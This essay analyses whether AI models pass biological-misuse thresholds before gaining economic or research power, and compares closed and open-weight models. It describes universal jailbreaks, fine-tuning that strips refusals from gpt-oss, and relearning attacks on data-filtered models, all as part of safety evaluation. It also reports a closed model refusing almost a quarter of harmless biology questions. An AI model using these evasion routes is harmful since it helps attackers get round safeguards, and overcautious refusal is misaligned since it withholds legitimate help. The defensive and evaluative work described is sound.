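A model that excelled at virology but was useless at everything else would be above the biological threshold and have little economic value, so its developer could withhold the weights forever without much effect on who holds power.

Specialised biological models already exist. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost only about $1 million to train at 2021 prices. AlphaFold 2 can't do office work such as writing invoices, but it also can't coach a novice through an experiment. A model that could would have to understand vague questions, interpret pictures and work out what had gone wrong. Those skills are useful in many other jobs, so a model that could coach novices in virology but do little else would be surprising, though it is possible in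 principle.

A model that could do all the office work people do remotely, but was trained without any biology, could transform the economy despite starting with less knowledge of viruses than a schoolchild. It might soon acquire that knowledge. People who start a new office job often have to learn an unfamiliar subject from documents. The model would have to be able to do the same, so somebody could give it biology textbooks. Some remote jobs, such as analysing genetic data, are also in biology, so a model that could do literally all remote work would have to learn some.

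Righetti and colleagues also argue that the skills people use to build general AI models carry over to building biological ones. But they think a shortage of data may strongly limit the biological models, and they estimate that the experimental data behind AlphaFold 2 cost about $12 billion to produce. A model that could do nearly all remote work but could not obtain the hazardous material might be enormously powerful and still fall below the biological threshold.

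A model could in principle reach either level without the other, but it is harder to build one that can do office work without knowing biology than one that can do virology without office skills. Developers train general-purpose models on a bit of everything, so broadly capable models tend to gain some skill in biology whether or not their developers want it.

SecureBio's tests and the Remote Labor Index suggest that AI models' biological and economic capabilities have risen together over the past year. GPT-6 Astra, released thirteen months after GPT-5, scored 16 percentage points higher on SecureBio's virology test, 12 points higher on human pathogens and 14 points higher on world-class biology. The comparison is rough because the newer scores leave out questions the model refused to answer. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of freelance projects completed rose from 1.7% with GPT-5 to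 about 21% with GPT-6 Astra.

The link is much weaker from one release to the next. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was two months older. Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges set by the security company Irregular, while Sol solved 34. Astra also did better on OpenAI's AI research tests. But it scored 6 points lower than Sol on world-class biology and about the same on human pathogens. Developers can evidently make a model much better at computer work without making it much better at biology, so models might not reach the thresholds in the same order at higher levels of ability.

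### From May 2025 to December 2026

The following dates matter most for the length of the gap:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic can't rule out that Claude Opus 4 is above its biological threshold |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology, and GPT-5 three weeks later |
| 11 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 |
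| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as High in biology and hacking, but not in self-improvement |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has reached its Critical level for hacking |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, which completes 41.3% of the freelance projects |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates High in self-improvement |

OpenAI's ratings allow the fairest comparison because one company judged both levels under one framework. At its High level for self-improvement, a model is like an extra engineer for every researcher. This level is a reasonable measure of when a model becomes power-relevant, because a company that had such a model to itself would gain noticeably, though not necessarily decisively, on its rivals.

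OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High for AI self-improvement in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, still below the company's threshold for High on that test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating, which came exactly sixteen months after ChatGPT agent's High rating in biology.

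Other measures of power give different answers, here counted from the release of Claude Opus 4:

| Measure of power | When a model reached it | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some advantage to a sole holder, in coding or surveillance | Possibly by May 2025 | None |
| Anthropic's early-warning level for automated research, on METR's view of what is plausible | By 15 July 2026 | Under 14 months |
| OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | 3 September 2026 | 15 months |
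| Two-fifths of the freelance projects | 9 November 2026 | 17½ months |
| OpenAI's High level for self-improvement | 17 November 2026 | 18 months |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold, on its own judgement | Not yet | Over 18 months |
| Decisive economic advantage | Not yet | Over 18 months |

The starting point is just as disputable, because the 2025 warning may have been a false alarm. By July 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5, which it considered a serious help to well-resourced attackers. Counting from that month, the gap to OpenAI's self-improvement rating is only four months.

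Which threshold is reached first also depends on the biological level chosen. GPT-6.2 Astra is High in both self-improvement and biology, but it is not Critical in biology, the level that covers help for experts with new weapons. If developers withheld weights only at the Critical level, OpenAI's models would have become power-relevant before reaching the biological threshold. The claim that misuse comes first therefore applies to the High level, which covers help for novices with known weapons.

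"Long before" is fair for decisive advantage, which no company has yet reached, but it exaggerates the gap for power-relevance, which was between one and one and a half years on most of these measures. Calendar months may also be the wrong unit for the gap, because the pace of progress has changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On that estimate, the eighteen months after Opus 4 contained about 31 months of progress at the older pace, since five months were at the old speed and thirteen at double speed. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the figure could be from 22 to 44 months.

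If developers had stopped releasing open models once they reached the level of Opus 4, those models would now be too far behind to be much of a counterweight, only a year and a half later. Faster progress brings powerful models sooner, but it doesn't narrow the gap in ability between them and the last open model.

### The case that the gap is closing

Mowshowitz thinks the remaining wait could be very short. He says a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. If he is right and one company reaches that point well ahead of the others, it could have a decisive lead by late 2027, about two and a half years after Opus 4.

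Evidence from inside Anthropic makes this more plausible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from another Anthropic figure, that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output.

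Kwa had to assume that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. His estimate is compatible with Anthropic's public statement in August that its research was not yet moving twice as fast, because research work has diminishing returns and doubling output may not double progress. Webull reports that Anthropic had become less confident of that statement because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that AI research abilities are getting harder to measure. A company could therefore cross its AI research threshold some time before it had a test that showed this.

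Todd suggested two less dramatic explanations for the acceleration. Anthropic might have been catching up, or it might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. METR has since examined the company's internal data and, according to Lorica, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

### The case that the gap stays wide

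Before a capable model can change the economy, businesses have to reorganise their work around it, check what it produces and decide who is liable for its mistakes. Lorica points out that METR's results on well-defined tasks may be a poor guide to this more complex work.

Tasks that AI can't do also limit the gains from automating the rest. Suppose AI did for free the work that now makes up 30% of the economy's costs. If the other 70% cost as much as before, the same spending would buy at most 43% more output. That would be an extraordinary boom, but a single company would capture only part of the gains.

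The company would also need capital to buy or rent enough chips to run its model on a huge scale. Outside software, it would need factories, land and equipment that other people own. Regulation would add more delay. New medicines would still need clinical trials, and a government alarmed by one company's lead could break up the company or make it license the model. These obstacles would give rivals time to train something similar, and even a large lead is not decisive if they catch up before the company can use it.

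This is a good argument that no company will soon dominate the whole economy. It is weaker for AI research, where the developer can adopt its own model without persuading customers. At Anthropic, Claude went from writing almost none of the merged code to writing most of it in little more than a year. The argument is also weak for hacking, which could shift power between states without visibly affecting economic growth. OpenAI already describes GPT-6 Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

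## Why a model above the threshold is hard to open, and whether data filtering changes that

If models become dangerous in biology a year or more before they bring economic power, it matters a lot whether developers can publish weights in the meantime. The argument's third premise is that nobody can responsibly publish a model above the biological threshold. The protections that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2025 support this premise, because nearly all of them work only while the developer keeps the weights private.

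### What the threshold triggered

Anthropic concluded from talks with biosecurity experts that making a biological weapon takes a long time and often goes wrong, so an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly. OpenAI also expected an attacker to seek help over weeks or months. Both companies therefore worried less about a single dangerous answer than about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. A company that sees every request has many chances to notice an attacker who keeps returning for help.

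Anthropic's main new protection for Claude Opus 4 was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower systems searched past conversations for jailbreaks that the classifiers had missed. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and let some vetted organisations use the model with fewer blocks.

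OpenAI checked all of ChatGPT agent's traffic in two stages. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model judged whether the content was dangerous. The company banned people who tried to use the agent to create a biological threat, and said it might report extreme cases to the police. It was also building a programme to give trusted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version.

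| Protection | What happens once the weights are public |
| --- | --- |
| Training the model to refuse | It lasts until somebody trains the refusals away |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | The developer can publish them too, but users decide whether to run them |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer can't see what people do on their own machines |
| Account bans | Nobody needs an account |
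| Fewer restrictions for vetted users | Anyone can have fewer restrictions |
| Fixes for newly found jailbreaks | They reach only people who choose to install them |
| Controls against theft of the weights | There is nothing left to steal |

A few of these protections could partly survive. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a developer could work with the companies that host open models for paying customers, since those companies know which models they are running. But an attacker could avoid them by running the model on a private machine.

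OpenAI's tests give some idea of how much the other protections add to refusals. Its biosafety experts wrote especially difficult prompts, and ChatGPT agent's training alone produced safe responses to 87.9% of them. The company relied on its other protections for the remaining 12%. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all of them. If the weights had already been public, attackers could have kept using the unpatched version.

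OpenAI also gave people without a biology background written tests about producing two known biological agents. With the protected version of ChatGPT agent, they averaged 50.5% on one test and 36.9% on the other, compared with 44.7% and 37.8% without ChatGPT agent. The product didn't help them much, but OpenAI reported no scores for people using an unprotected version, so the protections may have worked or the model may not have been able to help much even without them.

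The rules on theft conflict with publication most directly. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for Opus 4. It required two people to approve access to the weights, for example, and limited how fast data could leave its systems to make such a large file hard to copy unnoticed. The controls were meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, though not the most capable state hackers. Anthropic reasoned that a thief could run the model without any monitoring and question it for as long as they liked. Publishing the weights would let the same criminals and terrorists do this, so a developer that is required to guard a model's weights from theft cannot publish them.

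Anthropic's 2025 policy also required expert testers to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from the model. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that passing these tests may be "difficult or impossible" if it releases the weights.

So Anthropic could hardly have published Opus 4 without breaking its own policy. That doesn't settle whether publishing it would have been irresponsible, because the policy also covered models that Anthropic merely couldn't show to be safe.

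### How OpenAI came to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5 as a High model. The larger model can run on a single high-end chip, and the smaller one on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. On general tests the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model was below the High threshold as released. OpenAI then asked whether attackers could raise it to High with further training, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

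*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate what an attacker could do with an open model. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which is little evidence of what it can do after an attacker has changed it. OpenAI's researchers instead changed the model themselves, as an attacker would. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version that hardly ever refused, and another that they also trained to be as good as possible at biology and at searching the web. They used OpenAI's own training system, which was probably better than anything a real attacker would have.

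The resulting biology model was roughly as good as o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Faulty published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
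| Faulty unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of SecureBio's four tests | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold even after this hostile training. Wallace and colleagues thought releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered. Their comparison probably overstates the increase, because they didn't give the other models the same training.

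This was a much better test than counting refusals, and the decision to publish seems defensible. But GPT-5 had also scored about the same as o3 in biology, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High. The company published one model and restricted the other in the same week, although the measured difference between them in biology was small.

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its methods before the release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI considered only changes it could make within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR was particularly interested in the test on faulty published protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A model that passed it might have looked much more like a High model.

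METR also asked what results would have led OpenAI to rate gpt-oss High. OpenAI replied that it had fixed internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came. METR notes that OpenAI left some later scenarios out of the exercise, such as a biology start-up doing major retraining for good reasons and publishing a more dangerous version.

### Absolute and marginal danger

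OpenAI's two questions correspond to different rules for deciding what to publish. A developer following an absolute rule withholds any model above a fixed level of danger. A developer following a marginal rule withholds a model only if publishing it would add a lot to the danger that already exists.

The usual source for the marginal rule is a paper by Kapoor and colleagues, who define marginal risk as the extra risk of misuse that open models create beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They want anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to describe the attack, the existing risk and the existing defences. That person should then give evidence of the risk open models add, consider how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete.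 One study, for example, had found that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that information was already on the internet.

That criticism was fair in early 2024, but it is weaker against later tests such as SecureBio's, which consist of questions that people can't answer by searching.

The absolute and marginal rules often give different answers. Suppose that researchers can score a model's danger from 0 to 100. The absolute rule forbids publishing anything above 60, and the marginal rule forbids publishing anything more than 5 points above the best open model:

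| Best open model | New model | Absolute rule | Marginal rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 67 | Withhold | Publish |
| 58 | 62 | Withhold | Publish |
| 20 | 55 | Publish | Withhold |
| 50 | 53 | Publish | Publish |

In the top row, withholding the new model would deprive people of its benefits and prevent very little harm, since attackers already have something almost as good. That is the best case for the marginal rule, but small steps add up. If the best open model scores 40 and each new one adds 4 points, every release satisfies the marginal rule, yet the sixth scores 64. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual increase and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

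The marginal rule also makes the decision to release a model depend on what competitors have released. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. While it was testing gpt-oss, two more Chinese models came out, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Within a few weeks, other companies' releases had made gpt-oss look safer to publish, although they did not change the model itself.

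OpenAI judged that gpt-oss satisfied both rules, so we can't tell from this case what the company would do if they conflicted. The third premise is easy to defend under an absolute rule, but under a marginal rule it applies mainly to the first developer to reach a new level of danger and is much weaker once someone else has published an equally dangerous model. Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that marginal risk is enough to decide whether to release a model, because their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing it or the downsides of withholding it.

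### Meta and Google

Meta's policy mattered most for open weights in 2025, because Meta was the large American developer best known for publishing them. Its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* defined risk levels by the uplift a model gives towards a catastrophic attack. Meta promised to withhold models at the high level, and to "stop development" of a model at the critical level if it could not reduce the danger.

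Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* replaced that policy. The equivalent sentence still promises protective measures at the critical level but no longer mentions stopping development. Meta says the new standards apply whether it publishes a model, offers controlled access to it or keeps it closed. It once treated publication as its normal practice and now lists it as one of several options. If Meta applies the standards consistently, they should be hardest to meet for open models, because publication would remove most ways to reduce the danger.

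Google's framework seems to give it more freedom to publish its models. Google first treated Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as possibly at its critical level for biology, then decided that the model was below it. The biological threshold would therefore not have prevented Google from publishing the model. Google DeepMind (2025) has since added a level for models that are dangerously good at manipulating people, which gives the company another possible reason to withhold one. Google publishes a separate family of smaller models called Gemma and keeps the weights of its main Gemini models private. It has good commercial reasons to do that anyway, so it is hard to tell from its behaviour whether the safety framework is why it withholds them.

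### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The main objection to the argument is that a developer might use data filtering to keep hazardous biology out of a strong general model. The third premise would still be true of models above the threshold, but developers could keep their models below it and continue to release them openly.

OpenAI tried a mild form of filtering on gpt-oss. It reused filters from GPT-4o to remove some hazardous text, and it cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general capability but had not had the same cut. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as they would have expected without the cut. They think this may mean that an attacker would gain little by adding more biology text. But they didn't test restoring the documents OpenAI had removed,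 which they admit might help an attacker.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data much more thoroughly. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. These documents made up about 8% of the main training data. In a more selective version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

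The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of questions on subjects related to biological weapons. The questions are harmless, and many are easy to guess. Always picking the longest of the four answers would get 46% right. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tested their models without showing the choices together. On this second, harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no visible loss in unrelated abilities.

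The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models were resistant to up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier defences, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training the filtered models on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, so ordinary users would be unlikely to restore it by accident.

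This is a large improvement on earlier defences, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands more. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good data. The public questions and their accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect. This argument is plausible for a lone novice but less convincing for a well-funded group with its own biologists, although such a group would also need the model less.

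Later work has made relearning harder still. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression of the unwanted knowledge throughout training, using medical text as a stand-in for hazardous biology. To restore the model to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. But the model had only a billion parameters, and few people would want a general assistant that knew no medicine. A developer would have to remove a much narrower body of knowledge while preserving useful biology.

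Data filtering may work better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced knowledge of the unwanted subject more in larger models. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b, so the trend may not continue up to the strongest models.

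Several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have mentioned filtering their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it measured success. No one has yet publicly shown that filtering kept a leading general model below a biological threshold it would otherwise have crossed.

### Specialised biology models

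Developers of specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have relied more heavily on filtering. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells when training their DNA model. ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins when training their protein model.

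Filtering may be a weaker defence for models trained on genomes than for those trained on text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers found in 2025 that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the genomes left out of its training data improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how well the model would have performed without filtering, so it isn't clear how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored. Many viral genomes are public, so an attacker may not face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues hope for with text.

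*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measure how robust data filtering is, including how much computing an attacker would need to restore the missing knowledge. The paper also notes that a model giving poor answers about viruses may still have learned something useful about them from related sequences, which ordinary tests of its answers could miss. A developer would also have to examine the model's internal workings before concluding that it lacks this knowledge.

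These limits matter less for the distribution of power than for biosecurity, because specialised models have little economic value outside biology. But an open general model could use an open biology model as a tool, so a developer that had removed virology from its general model would still have to worry about the biology models other people had released.

### Looking up what the model was never taught

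A model trained on filtered data can still use information it is given while answering a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. An additional defence, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, made models worse at using the summaries. None of the defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the information.

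A developer that keeps a model's weights private can decide what the model may search for. With open weights, users can connect the model to the web or give it a library of papers. The gpt-oss results suggest that this access matters a lot. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the hostile version's improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing. Further training in biology seems to have contributed less.

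O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find something by searching, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. This argument is good for single facts but weaker when the task involves finding twenty sources, noticing that two of them disagree and adapting the result to a particular laboratory. SecureBio thought ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at this sort of task. The models with the most economic value would probably also be the best at it.

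Filtering should help most with knowledge that isn't written down clearly on the web, such as why a particular experiment keeps failing. That is also the knowledge novices seem to need most. But a strong model might work some of it out from general biology and chemistry, and nobody has published a test of this on a filtered model near the frontier.

A developer that wanted to rely on filtering could test it by training a filtered model, giving it web access and good tools, attacking it at least as hard as OpenAI attacked gpt-oss, and checking whether people using the result came near the biological threshold. If they did not, the developer would have a strong case for publishing the weights. The test would be expensive, because a developer has to choose its training data before it knows how dangerous the finished model will be.

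The developer might not have to give up biology altogether. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company with a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and the full version to trusted users. The company would need fairly few resources to teach the filtered model the missing material, while an attacker would need many. A developer could adapt this plan by publishing only the filtered weights. Everyone could then have their own copy of a model that can write software, run an office or help with most research, but the developer would decide who could use the full version for work on dangerous pathogens and on vaccines against them.

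## Open-weight models that reached the same level

According to the argument's fourth premise, open releases of general-purpose models will stop before the models can do much to check concentrated power. By December 2026, releases had not stopped at the biological threshold. Developers had published several open-weight models that answered biology questions at least as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had treated as above its threshold.

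### Biology scores

The broadest comparison comes from Reflection, the American developer that introduced Beam in November 2026. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection ran SecureBio's tests on Beam and 12 other open-weight models. SecureBio had run earlier versions of the same tests on GPT-5 in August 2025 and on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

| Test | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best open-weight model, November 2026 |
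| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology, text-only questions | 46.0% | not given | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 64.7% | 61.0% (Beam) |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-class biology | 47.6% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI, respectively. Open models clearly beat GPT-5 on the first three tests and matched it on the fourth. On virology, at least six of the 13 scored above 50%, so the result did not depend on one exceptional model. Kimi K3 was the only open model to reach GPT-5's score on world-class biology, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

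Reflection had a reason to welcome high scores for its competitors, because it justified publishing Beam partly by arguing that Beam added little to what other open models could already do. The tests had also changed; the virology test, for example, went from 322 questions in April 2026 to 279 in July. But SecureBio's reference scores for human experts hardly moved between versions (from 30.8% to 31% on human pathogens, and from 32.4% to 33% on molecular biology), which suggests that the questions stayed about as hard. A ten-point lead on virology probably reflects a real difference, though gaps of two or three points mean little.

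Claude Opus 4 is harder to compare. SecureBio found that it refused over 90% of the questions on human pathogens and more than half of those on molecular biology. It did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but those may have been the easier ones. So these tests don't show whether open models have caught up with Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic protected.

By late 2025, open models had nearly caught up with Opus 4 on general knowledge. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reported that Opus 4 scored 90.2 on a broad test of academic knowledge and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3. The gap was wider on real software bugs, where Opus 4 scored 66.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56.2.

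Open models also did well on tasks that required tools. Reflection gave the 13 models ten problems in designing DNA fragments, and 11 of the models solved every problem at least once. GLM-5.2 and two others succeeded on every attempt.

These scores don't show that an open model would get a novice to a working weapon, and neither did GPT-5's. In Reflection's small planning trial, eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored zero, and so did nine of the ten using Beam. Laboratory trials should be more informative, and Reflection says it is in the early stages of running them for more capable models.

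Still, OpenAI did not require proof before treating GPT-5 as High. A developer applying the same caution would struggle to justify placing Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 below the threshold. As far as anyone can tell from question tests, open models have reached the level at which OpenAI began taking precautions.

### How far behind open models are

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The best measurements concern hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The lag was somewhat longer on long simulated attacks, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

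CAISI (2026) got similar results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. The model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Estimates for biology are much rougher. SaferAI, a non-profit, reportedly found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports this result without separating the two subjects. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lead of closed models at around four months, but that figure appears to be Epoch AI's estimate for general capability, so it shouldn't count as a measurement of biology.

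The scores in the table above give a separate estimate of the lag for each test. On molecular biology, Kimi K3 passed GPT-5.5 about three months after GPT-5.5 came out. On world-class biology, open-weight models took almost a year to match GPT-5. On human pathogens, GLM-5.2 had passed GPT-5 within about ten months, but seven months after GPT-5.5 came out, no model in Reflection's comparison had reached its score.

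The open-weight lag in biology is probably between three months and a year, and longest for the rarest knowledge. Not counting the questions it refused, GPT-6 Astra scored about 5 points above Beam on human pathogens but about 14 points above Kimi K3 on world-class biology. Rare knowledge matters more for the higher thresholds, which concern help for experts, than for the novice threshold that companies applied in 2025. Open models may therefore reach the novice threshold soon after closed ones but take much longer to reach the expert thresholds.

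The lag might be shorter for a determined attacker, because published scores measure models as released and an attacker can modify them. When GPT-5 came out, a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had modified to mimic an attacker's was already about as good at biology as GPT-5.

Governments have published little that would narrow the estimate. CAISI's summary of its GLM-5.2 assessment compares how many sensitive biology questions the model blocks, but not how well it answers them. The two governments' joint test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. Reflection tested Kimi K3 but not its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on some rankings.

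### What the models refuse

For *BioTIER*, SecureBio's researchers put 542 questions to each of 52 models from ten developers. They thought a public model should refuse 398 of them, and included the other 144, which are harmless, to identify models that refuse too much.

| Model | Weights | Dangerous questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | just over 90% |
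| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% |

Every open model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious model, also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones. These figures are rough. When Reflection repeated the test with different judge models, gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3% of the dangerous questions. Beam refused 64.6% and answered 97.2% of the harmless questions, so open developers can do better.

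In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. This is probably compatible with SecureBio's finding about GLM-5.2. Dual-use tasks have legitimate purposes, whereas many of SecureBio's questions relate directly to causing a catastrophe, and even a permissive model may refuse some of those.

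Refusals matter less for open models than for closed ones, since anyone with the weights and some skill can train them away. An attacker hardly needs that skill with DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions. Consulting another five models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio didn't check whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 is more worrying than DeepSeek-V3.1 in this respect, because it combined a low refusal rate with the best virology score of any open model that Reflection tested.

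SecureBio also recorded a closed developer strengthening its protections after release. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, after Google added filters outside the model. Z.ai could do the same on its own servers but not for the copies that people have downloaded. Closed protections can also weaken without notice. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over roughly the same period.

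### Moonshot and Z.ai hold back on hacking

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that the company promised to release the weights on 27 July.

In the meantime, the British and American testing institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Moonshot released the weights as promised, though under a restrictive licence, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

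Z.ai was the first of the two companies to delay a release. In August it warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold the weights back for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It worked with vetted security partners during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with them.

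Moonshot went further in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing hacking-related material from the training text and the model's practice tasks while keeping general coding. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), a Reuters story.

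Removing the data had a limited effect. On Moonshot's internal test, the released model succeeded at 81.0% of the hacking tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with that data included. The failure rate doubled, but the released model was still very capable. It remained much stronger at hacking than Kimi K3 (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The weights appeared on the hosting site Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

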